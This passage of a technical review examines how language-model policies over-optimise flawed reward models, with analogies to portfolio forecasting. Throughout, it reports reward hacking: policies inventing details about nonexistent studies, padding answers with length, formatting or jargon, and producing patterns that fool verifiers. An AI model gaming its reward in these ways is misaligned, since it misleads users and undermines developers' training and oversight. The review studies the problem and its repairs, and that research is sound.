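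Three other experiments from 2026 trained policies, with different outcomes. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks. The score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy reward rose to 72%. On science questions, the score fell 22 points. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, as the proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was only 0.007 at step 45. This is probably an average per token, since a divergence that small between whole answers could account for a change of at most 8 points. By the end of training, the answers contained more citations and legal jargon but were far less accurate.

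The decline was much smaller in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which trained small Qwen and Llama models with a KL penalty and used the average of two larger reward models as the true reward. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in true reward, but the true reward mostly levelled off instead of falling. Its largest drop from the peak was 0.10 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues attribute the small drop to the KL penalty, and the drop was larger in a run with a weaker penalty than in runs with stronger ones.

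In their most revealing result, two proxy reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, each ranked 79.8% of test pairs correctly. Neither could check facts, but they overrated different things. The Qwen-based model gave high scores to confident details, while the Llama-based model favoured explanations of how the user could look up the answer. The table shows how the trained policies responded to ordinary factual questions and to questions about studies, laws and companies that do not exist.

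| | Left factual questions unanswered (Qwen / Llama policy) | Invented details about nonexistent things (Qwen / Llama policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% / 21% | 83% / 95% |
| Trained on the Qwen-based reward model | 10% / 10% | 97% / 100% |
| Trained on the Llama-based reward model | 67% / 98% | 17% / 30% |

Two reward models with the same accuracy thus produced opposite faults. Neither gave lower scores to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion, yet the policies gave such answers about as often as before. The formula for the best policy predicts this, because training raises an answer's probability only if it scores higher than the alternatives. If a reward model gives good and bad answers the same score, the bad ones stay about as common as they were.

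### Heavy tails and independent errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL penalty is enough to prevent over-optimisation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their answer depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise.

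With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can obtain an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x². Errors above 1,000 then occur in one answer in a million. A policy that raises their share to 1% gains about 20 points of proxy reward, with a KL divergence of 0.08. Another policy gains the same 20 points by raising the share of errors above a million to one answer in 100,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. In both cases, the quality of nearly all the answers is unchanged. With normally distributed scores, a gain of 10 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of 50.

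Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light tails. If the true reward and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they looked at two open reward models' scores on tens of thousands of text sequences. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme scores found none that a policy could usefully exploit. If a policy produced the best of these texts 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. This is fairly good evidence that the two models' scores were light-tailed, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors.

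Independence is the more doubtful assumption, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. The model with one bad answer in a thousand shows why it matters. Its errors are never larger than 3 in either version, so their tails are very light, but strong optimisation still leaves almost only bad answers because the errors occur only on those answers.

### The angle between the two rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains over-optimisation geometrically. It represents each policy by its occupancy measure, the record of visits and actions described earlier. The attainable measures form a shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space. If the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward at first. When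 the policy reaches a face, it can go no further in that direction, so it moves along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy most, which may lower the true reward.

This happens in the earlier example with a chi-squared penalty. The policy reaches a face when the worst answer's probability hits zero, and the true reward falls from then on.

Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of simulated environment, true reward and proxy reward, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. They generated the rewards at random and counted even tiny drops, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in practice. Drops were less likely when the angle between the true and proxy rewards was smaller. They also derived a rule for stopping early that prevented every drop when given a correct upper limit on the angle. Stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on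 average, depending on the environment, because the rule has to allow for the worst true reward within that limit.

### Accuracy among the best answers

A low average error on test data does not rule out a bad result after training. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently small expected error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error there are data distributions for which the best policy under the learned reward is much worse than it should be. Penalising departure from the reference policy doesn't remove the problem. In the two-answer model, for example, the average squared error is only 0.004, but at η = 10 the policy's average true reward is −0.96, when it could have scored 0.

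*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a proxy reward that is a scrambled version of the true reward. It assumes that both rewards are evenly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, so the KL divergence depends only on η. Optimisation multiplies the probability of an answer with proxy reward u by a factor proportional to e^(ηu), so errors at the top of the proxy's range matter far more than errors at the bottom.

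The next table applies their formula to two faulty proxies. One ranks the worse half of the answers correctly and the better half in reverse. The other ranks the best 10% correctly and the rest in reverse. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.50.

| η | KL | Perfect proxy | Better half reversed | Only best 10% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
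| 10 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The proxy with the better half reversed gets 75% of pairs right, but training on it eventually loses nearly all of the initial gain. The other gets only 19% right, yet under high optimisation pressure it works almost as well as a perfect proxy. At low pressure it makes the policy worse, so accuracy at the top is enough only for a developer who optimises hard. Both proxies also rank the best answers above all the others, or at least in the top half. Neither column shows how a reward model fails when it ranks one terrible answer first, as in the earlier examples.

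Zhang and colleagues found that rubrics are least accurate on the best answers, where accuracy matters most. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics for a set of prompts, and the researchers compared the rubric scores with GPT-4.1's direct judgments of which answer was better. The two agreed on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The researchers counted ties as errors, and good answers often tied, so 40.3% does not mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. Revising the rubrics to separate four pairs of excellent answers raised agreement to 68.9% and 49.2%.

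The revised rubrics also improved training. On medical prompts, a policy trained with the original rubrics beat a comparison model 21.7% of the time, and one trained with rubrics revised on four pairs beat it 31.4% of the time. With longer training in medicine and finance, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained with rubrics revised on several diverse pairs declined much later.

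### Training changes the answers

So far an investor and a developer face much the same problem, since both optimisers pick out overrated items from a list. But an investor too small to move prices doesn't change a share's expected return by buying it, so the forecasts stay as accurate across the market however aggressively the investor optimises. A developer's training changes which answers the policy gives, and a feature that indicated quality in the old answers may not do so in the new ones.

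Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, even though beyond some length extra words add nothing. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Quality is −((L − 400)/100)², where L is the length, so the ideal answer has 400 words. The reward model's score is proportional to length. As optimisation pressure grows, the best policy's answers get longer and longer on average, while the standard deviation stays at 50.

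| Average length | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 32 |
| Average quality | −4.25 | −1.25 | −0.25 | −1.25 | −4.25 |
| Correlation of score and quality | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0 | −0.94 | −0.98 |

The reward model is the same in every column, but its scores have a nearly perfect positive correlation with quality on the original answers and a nearly perfect negative one on the final answers. The gain in quality is 2.83d − 0.5d², where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted the same form to best-of-n sampling.

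Real policies drift in similar ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy can exploit this pattern for as long as the reward model stays fixed. In one of Wang and colleagues' pairings, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens during training. They estimate that length accounted for 14% to 30% of the growing gap between proxy and true reward, depending on the pairing, though this estimate is based on correlations.

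They also compared training with best-of-n sampling, which can only choose among answers the reference policy already gives. To measure how much of the gap came from formatting, such as headings and bullet points, they stripped the formatting from the answers and scored them again. With the Qwen policy and the Qwen-based reward model, formatting explained none of the gap under best-of-n sampling, even with 256 draws. It also explained none after 100 steps of training, but 35% after 600 steps.

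## Ranking against calibration: experiments with reward models and value estimates

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of a reward model's scores, while most training methods also use their sizes. Training on two reward models that are equally good at picking the best of several answers could therefore produce very different policies. Testing whether calibration makes that difference would require holding the ranking fixed and changing only the sizes of the scores, which few experiments come close to doing.

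### Two verifiers that select equally well

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for coding agents, which are language models that fix software faults by editing files and running commands over many turns. Each reward model, or verifier, takes the record of an attempt as input and classifies whether the attempt fixed the fault. Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes" rather than "no".

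With two early verifiers, A and B, picking the highest-scoring attempt raised the share of faults fixed by similar amounts, 4.7 points with A and 4.5 with B. But when the scores were used as training rewards, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while the one trained with B became unstable and collapsed.

Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, so a verifier that always gave one correct attempt 0.9 and scored the rest at random between 0 and 0.8 would select perfectly. But Shum and colleagues trained on 16 attempts per fault, which uses all 16 scores, so they also measured calibration error and AUC, which covers the ranking of all attempts. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's.

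In a later experiment, they trained policies with four kinds of reward. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on four benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests plus SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM, their final verifier | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Unit tests | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
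| A "poorly calibrated" verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward in the first row adds 1 to the verifier's score if the attempt passes the tests and subtracts 0.5 if the attempt is unfinished. The verifier's score never exceeds 1, so a failed attempt can't outrank a successful one. Errors in its scores can reorder attempts only among the successes or among the failures.

### How miscalibration distorts the update

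Shum and colleagues also explain in theory why calibration matters. In the simplest form of training, each attempt's score determines how strongly training pushes up its probability. Ideally, the push would depend on whether the attempt was correct. If attempts that score 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, each gets a push that is 0.3 too large on average. Shum and colleagues conclude that a calibrated score gives the same update on average as correctness itself, and that miscalibration biases the update and makes it noisier.

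The last claim is too strong. Suppose a policy gives a right answer and a wrong answer equally often, and the verifier scores both at 0.5. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but training on them changes nothing. Training on correctness would favour the right answer. Miscalibration also doesn't always add noise. Halving every calibrated score miscalibrates them but cuts the variance of the update to a quarter.

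Their actual training method normalises the scores for each fault as GRPO does, which removes any shift or scale factor common to those scores. Calibration error includes these errors along with harmful ones, even though the normalisation makes them harmless.

Comparing A and B doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because the verifiers also differ in ranking and training data. Both were trained on 20,000 attempts, but A's data had two successes for every failure and came from several models and datasets, while B's had one success for every four failures and came from a single dataset. The "poorly calibrated" verifier in the table was trained on 5,000 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM, and also had a lower AUC.

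In a better comparison from the same paper, Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of successes to failures in the training data and tested the resulting verifiers on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a coding model.

| Successes to failures in training data | AUC | Faults fixed by picking the best of 32 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.734 | 70.2% | 0.157 |
| 1 to 8 | 0.738 | 70.6% | 0.541 |

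These two rank about equally well but differ enormously in calibration. The paper does not report training one policy on each, which would have been close to the ideal experiment.

In theory, a verifier trained on eight times as many failures per success divides the odds of success by eight, which preserves the order. Four attempts with calibrated scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 would then score 0.53, 0.23, 0.11 and 0.05. After normalisation, the calibrated scores push the four attempts by +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, and the miscalibrated scores push them by +1.6, 0.0, −0.6 and −1.0. The policy would learn almost nothing from the second-best attempt, but it would still learn to favour the best and avoid the worst. This distortion is real but hardly enough to explain a collapse, and B's poorer ranking seems a more likely cause.

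### Two judges built on the same model

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems and varied only the reward. Two of the rewards came from judges that used the same 27-billion-parameter model and the same question about whether an answer was correct. The "softmax judge" used the model's probabilities for the option letters. The "decision model" used an extra output layer trained to give probabilities for multiple-choice decisions.

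The researchers calibrated both judges on the same 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze them. The calibration fits two numbers that scale and shift the log-odds, so it leaves the ranking unchanged. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the gaps between scores affects training.

They checked both judges on the 25,600 answers that the policy produced in each run. This is a stricter test than a fixed benchmark because the answers change as the policy learns.

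| Reward | Calibration error during training | AUC during training | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Softmax judge | 0.141 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 0.074 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The decision model had half the softmax judge's calibration error, and its policy matched one trained on the answer key. That policy's 1.3-point lead over the softmax judge's policy is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, each reward had only one training run, and retesting one checkpoint changed its score by about a point. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains the better policy.

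They attribute the small difference to the make-up of the groups. In 57% of groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the policy could not learn much from either judge. The decision model's advantage in ranking applied only to the other 43%. In groups with exactly one right answer, the decision model ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the softmax judge.

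Better calibration would also probably help little here because both judges' scores were too low on average. The decision model's average score was 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, and the softmax judge's was 0.09 to 0.13 below. Calibration error can't be smaller than this average shortfall, which accounts for most of it in both cases. If a judge's scores are too low by the same amount for every answer to a problem, subtracting the group's mean removes the error completely. If only the right answers' scores are too low, the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks, which mostly slows training.

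The study therefore doesn't isolate calibration either. The better-calibrated judge also ranked better, and the difference in results was within the noise.

In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on 1,758 problems that the original policy usually failed. The decision model's average probability was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. The policy trained with it reached 74.1% on MATH500, against 75.3% with the answer key, and the difference was again not significant. They attribute the shortfall to overconfidence. But the reward in this experiment also gave partial credit for correct steps, so right answers averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. That gap is about a third of the answer key's, and a smaller gap means slower learning. Consistent with this, accuracy was still at its original level halfway through the run, and accuracy on the training problems was still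 rising when the run ended.

### Changing the size alone

A clean test would train policies on several versions of one reward whose scores differ in size but agree on the order. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) comes close. Its reward depends on how a program's running time compares with stored times for human-written programs. Computers differ in speed, so the researchers corrected the measured times with a multiplier and a constant before comparing them. They trained 16 models, one for each of eight corrections in each of two set-ups, and the choice of correction made almost no difference to the results. All eight corrections were plausible, though, so the experiment tested only small errors in size.

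A large error in the size of scores can matter, as it did when Razin and colleagues shrank the true reward on half of the prompts. Their experiment remains the clearest evidence that size matters by itself, though it concerns the spread of scores between prompts more than their calibration as probabilities.

### How well benchmark accuracy predicts training results

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, which depends only on how they order answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works. Most of its benchmark asks a reward model to find the one good answer among four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling on seven other tests.

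The results were different when they trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good ones. Some top-scoring reward models barely helped. These had started from a different version of the language model than the policy had, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

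The LMArena experiment with nine reward models was more favourable to accuracy, which predicted people's votes better than any other measure of agreement with human preferences. In that experiment each reward model only picked preferred answers from a fixed set, and the policy then learned from the picks. Best-of-n sampling also uses only the order of scores for a fixed policy's answers, so it makes sense that a measure of order predicts both. PPO also uses the sizes of the scores and keeps changing the answers, and we can't tell from these experiments which of the two weakens the prediction.

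Accuracy also doesn't always predict best-of-n results well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of how well reward models judge answers for individual users. The benchmarks' rank correlations with results ranged from 0.09 to 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.03 to 0.37 for PPO.

Other studies also found that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts the outcome of training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported a weak positive correlation and found that equally accurate reward models led to different outcomes. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They then stopped counting a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer scored below the policy's average, since training pushes such answers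 down anyway. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain better, but still weakly. It partly tests whether scores fall on the right side of the policy's average, instead of testing only their order, so computing it requires knowing the policy.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that poor calibration may partly explain why benchmarks predict so badly, and recommends reporting calibration. Two comparisons of similar judges suggest that errors the policy can exploit matter more than calibration.

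In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising. Lai and colleagues then checked the reasons behind the judges' correct choices. On one benchmark, the reasons were unsound for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In one case, RRM-32B preferred a comforting answer because it used bullet points. A judge that favours bullet points can be right on most test pairs and still train a policy to write them. The same model family wrote the reference reasons and did the checking, so the exact percentages are less certain than the difference between them.

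In the other comparison, higher accuracy went with a worse policy. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used a small language model to recheck mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning this model for the job raised its recall, the share of correct answers it recognised, from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned model averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 57.3% with the original. Fine-tuning had made the model easier to fool, and the policy learned to produce patterns that the model wrongly accepted.

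A benchmark can also go out of date during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. This is why Razin and colleagues measured accuracy on the training prompts rather than on a general benchmark.

### Why the true reward is not always the best teacher

Shang and colleagues prove that training on a proxy can at first work better than training on the true reward when the policy often gives a mediocre answer. For example, an excellent answer might be worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and many bad ones −1. If the policy initially gives the mediocre answer far more often than the excellent one, training on these true rewards first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre answer. Training then almost stops, because an answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability and the excellent answer has become very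 rare. Giving the mediocre answer a false reward of −1 avoids this delay, so the policy learns the excellent answer sooner, even though the false reward has the wrong size and sign and ties the mediocre answer with the bad ones.

They saw the effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each sometimes led the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success taught it both. In other cases, only partial credit worked. Whether correctly sized rewards help therefore depends on what the policy can already do.

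### Choosing an action needs only the right one on top

A reward scores something that has already happened, while a value estimate predicts the total future reward from a situation (a state), or from taking a particular action in it. For example, a chess program might estimate that a move gives White a 70% chance of winning.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value only needs to rank the best action first. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8. Estimates of 50 and 3 lead to the right choice, while estimates of 8.9 and 9.1 lead to the wrong one, although each is off by only 1.1. The difference between the best and second-best true values, here 2, is called the action gap. If every error is smaller than half the gap, the agent will still pick the best action. When the gap is small, mistakes are more likely, but they also lose little value. Amir-massoud Farahmand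 formalised this in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) to explain why agents often act almost optimally long before their value estimates are accurate.

The errors become more dangerous when the agent learns from its own estimates. Many methods update the value of an action before the final outcome is known, setting it to the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. This is called bootstrapping.

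Suppose an agent can take 5 points now or open a door. Behind the door it can choose between 4 points and 1 point, which it estimates at 8 and 2. Once through the door, it would choose correctly. But bootstrapping gives opening the door a value of 8, so the agent gives up 5 points to get 4. Doubling both estimates preserves their order, but it distorts the comparison with the 5 points, which are on the correct scale. An investor with inflated forecasts has the same problem when comparing them with trading costs.

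Random errors are a further problem because they inflate value estimates even when they average zero. The agent uses the highest estimate in the next state, so the optimizer's curse applies again. With four equally good actions and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 1.03 too high. Bootstrapping passes this excess back to the previous state, where the agent takes another maximum. If each step back multiplies future value by 0.9 and every state has fresh errors of this size, the estimated values settle about 9 too high.

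In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found such overestimates in an agent that played Atari games. They reduced the overestimates by using one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to value it, and the agent played better on average. They also noted that overestimates do harm when they are larger for some states and actions than for others, but would do none if they were equal for every action.

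### Cal-QL: when a harmless error stops being common

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) studied value estimates that were too low. An agent can learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour before it starts acting. During this offline stage it can't test whether an untried action is as good as estimated, so a method called conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates of actions that the recordings don't support. This often produces a good policy with estimates far below the true values. When such agents began learning online, their performance dropped sharply before recovering.

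Suppose the best action is worth 10 but has an estimate of −20, and every other action has an estimate of −30. The best action still ranks first, so the agent starts by choosing it. While exploring, the agent tries an action worth 3. The estimate for that action rises towards 3, and once it passes −20, the agent switches to it. The estimates did no harm while they were all too low, but correcting one before the others put them in the wrong order.

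Cal-QL stops lowering an estimate once it reaches the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the recordings. If that policy earned 5 on average, the best action's estimate stays at 5 or above, so an action worth 3 no longer looks better, though one worth 7 still might. Nakamoto and colleagues call such estimates calibrated, by which they mean only that the estimates have a reasonable lower limit, not that they are right on average. The change takes about one line of code, and Cal-QL beat earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

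### Value models for language models

PPO trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. In the simplest case, training subtracts this prediction from the reward as a baseline. Errors in the baseline's size don't change the average update. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time and the value model predicts 0.9 instead of 0.5. A success then counts as +0.1 instead of +0.5, and a failure as −0.9 instead of −0.5. The difference between success and failure is still 1, so the average update is the same. But the average square of these values rises from 0.25 to 0.41, so the update is noisier. The predictors of success that *V₀* covers could supply such a baseline. Their ranking of problems doesn't matter for this purpose, but accurate sizes reduce the noise.

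PPO usually bootstraps from the value model as well, and the value model's errors then bias the update. With a common setting, the weight of the final reward falls by 5% for each token further from the end, so it is only 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end. What the policy learns at that token depends almost entirely on the value model.

Developers often start the value model as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score only finished answers. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) identified this as a cause of failed training on long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues first trained the value model on answers from the unchanged policy, using final rewards without bootstrapping. In a follow-up, *VAPO* (2025), the full method solved 60% of problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 11% without this preliminary training.

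These value models can be bad at ranking too. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found in *VinePPO* that the models were barely better than chance at picking the best of several next steps in a solution. They got better results by having the policy finish each partial solution several times and averaging the rewards. This takes more computation, but the estimates are right on average by construction.

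Agnihotri and Kapoor used the same idea to check their decision model's judgement of individual steps. They had the model locate the first error in each of 800 failed solutions. The policy solved the problem 13.3% of the time when it restarted just before that step, and 6.9% when it restarted just after. For a randomly chosen step, restarting before or after it made no difference. They then used the model's judgements to give failed answers up to half a point, while correct answers, identified by the answer key, received a full point. A failed answer could therefore never outrank a correct one, however wrong the judgement. The resulting policy reached 75.7% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% using the answer key alone, a difference too small to show that the partial credit helped.

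## Which repair fixes which error

Most repairs for faulty scores, such as the limit on partial credit in Agnihotri and Kapoor's last experiment, are partial. They change the size of the scores or limit how far the optimiser follows them, but few can correct scores that rank the options in the wrong order.

### Getting the overall size right

Richard Grinold gave investors a standard cure for forecasts that are all too large or too small in *Alpha Is Volatility Times IC Times Score* (1994). Start with a score for each asset, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If IC is the information coefficient, the score's correlation with subsequent returns, then regressing returns on the score gives

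forecast = volatility × IC × score.

Suppose an analyst with an IC of 0.05 gives a score of 2 to a share with a volatility of 30%. The forecast is 0.30 × 0.05 × 2 = 3%, even if the analyst expects the share to rise 50%.

The rule would have helped the investor who estimated the returns of 100 uncorrelated assets from 25 years of data and ended up with a utility of −300% of the best attainable. Those forecasts have an IC of about 0.045 for annual returns, and the rule shrinks each to a fifth of its size. The investor's utility rises to 20% of the best attainable, but the Sharpe ratio stays at 0.45 because the mix of assets hasn't changed. The investor also has to estimate the IC. With 500 independent forecasts, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.045, as large as the IC, and an estimate of twice the true value brings the utility down to zero.

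Correcting the size of a losing forecast won't make it profitable. In *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, Wright (2026) recalibrated forecasts for stock index futures and cut the loss from poor trading decisions by over 30%. Positions hit their limits 5.1% of the time instead of 16.0%. But the Sharpe ratio, measured during a market decline, only rose from −3.62 to −2.29.

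A developer can estimate the common factor from held-out comparisons by finding what number all the gaps between scores must be divided by for the predicted choices to match people's actual choices. Adjusting β or normalising the rewards has a similar effect. But *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that normalising as GRPO does can amplify the scores that the reward model is least sure of. Suppose four of eight answers score 0 and four score 1. GRPO pushes the better four up by 1 each. If the reward model mistakenly gives one of those four a 10, GRPO pushes that answer up by 2.6 and the other three good answers down by 0.2.

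### Reining in uneven sizes

When some forecasts are much more inflated than others, an investor can pull each one towards a more cautious starting value. In Fischer Black and Robert Litterman's method, the starting values are the expected returns that would make the whole market the optimal portfolio, so an investor with no forecasts of their own holds the market. An investor who has forecasts adjusts the starting values towards them, and adjusts further for the forecasts they trust more.

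For uncorrelated assets this is a weighted average. Suppose two assets both start with an expected return of 5%, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points. The investor forecasts 12% for the first, with a typical error of 4 points, and 11% for the second, with a typical error of 1 point. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared error gives 6.4% for the first asset and 9.8% for the second, which reverses their order. The adjustment can therefore correct a wrong ranking, but only if the investor knows which forecasts are unreliable. If the investor trusts a wrong forecast, the adjustment barely changes it.

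Bayes-Stein shrinkage, another common method, needs no such judgement. It moves every asset's average past return the same fraction of the way towards the average return of the minimum-variance portfolio. With n assets and T months of data, the fraction is (n + 2)/(n + 2 + Td²), where d² measures how widely the averages are spread relative to the assets' risk. For 10 assets, 60 months and a d² of 0.1, the fraction is two thirds.

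But moving every forecast by the same fraction towards the same number only multiplies the forecasts by a common factor and adds a constant, which, as we saw earlier, doesn't change the frontier of fully invested portfolios. Paskaramoorthy, Gebbie and van Zyl (2021), in *The efficient frontiers of mean-variance portfolio rules under distribution misspecification*, found in simulations that shrinkage methods mostly rescale the frontier. Most studies compare methods at one level of risk aversion, so a method that is only more cautious can appear to forecast better. When Paskaramoorthy and colleagues compared whole frontiers, plain averages did better than Bayes-Stein estimates, and improving the covariances helped more than improving the means. This is compatible with Chopra and Ziemba's finding that errors in expected returns are the most costly, because Bayes-Stein shrinkage leaves most of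 those errors in place.

Ranking the assets discards the sizes of the scores and keeps only their order. In a common version, the investor buys the top fifth of assets and shorts the bottom fifth in equal amounts. If the ranking is perfect, the assets are uncorrelated, and their standardised returns are normally distributed, this gives 89% of the best Sharpe ratio, compared with 80% for signs alone and 98% for evenly spaced ranks.

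Developers can limit extreme rewards with a ceiling or a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that a lower ceiling reduced reward hacking much as a stronger KL penalty did. Sigmoids worked better when centred so that rewards at the start of training fell near zero, where the curve is steepest. A sigmoid shifted to the right slowed early learning and led to reward hacking later.

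Any increasing transformation preserves the order of the scores. The earlier reward model gives a score of 2 to one bad answer in a thousand, whose true value is −1, and correctly scores the rest at 0 or 1. A sigmoid that keeps the gap between 0 and 1 can reduce the 2 to 1.15, but the bad answer still ranks highest.

| Optimisation pressure η | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers, original scores | 23% | 98% | 100% |
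| Bad answers, after the sigmoid | 0.4% | 0.9% | 81% |
| Average true reward, original scores | 0.54 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| Average true reward, after the sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.62 |

The sigmoid is very effective at moderate pressure, but the bad answer still dominates when the pressure is high enough. The sigmoid makes no difference to best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. A ceiling of exactly 1 would tie the bad answer with the good ones and keep its share below 0.2%. But if the rare answer with a score of 2 were truly excellent, the ceiling and the sigmoid would suppress it just as much.

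### Steadying the hedges

Making the estimated correlations less extreme is one way to reduce the oversized hedges that correlated assets produce. In the first example with two shares, the true correlation is 0.9, the true expected returns are 1 and 0.2, and the investor swaps the two forecasts.

| Correlation the investor uses | Sharpe ratio, swapped forecasts | Sharpe ratio, correct forecasts |
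|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | −1.49 | 1.89 |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | 1.24 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.88 |

Here a deliberately wrong correlation protects the investor against wrong forecasts, but it cuts the Sharpe ratio by more than half if the forecasts turn out to be right.

With many assets, shrinkage also corrects errors in the covariances. In a limited sample, some combinations of assets look much safer by chance than they are. If a combination's estimated variance is a quarter of its true variance, the optimiser takes a position four times too large. Ledoit, Wolf and Zhao (2018) note in *Efficient Sorting* that with more shares than days of data, the supposedly optimal weights become infinite. Two years of daily returns are too few for the 500 largest US companies.

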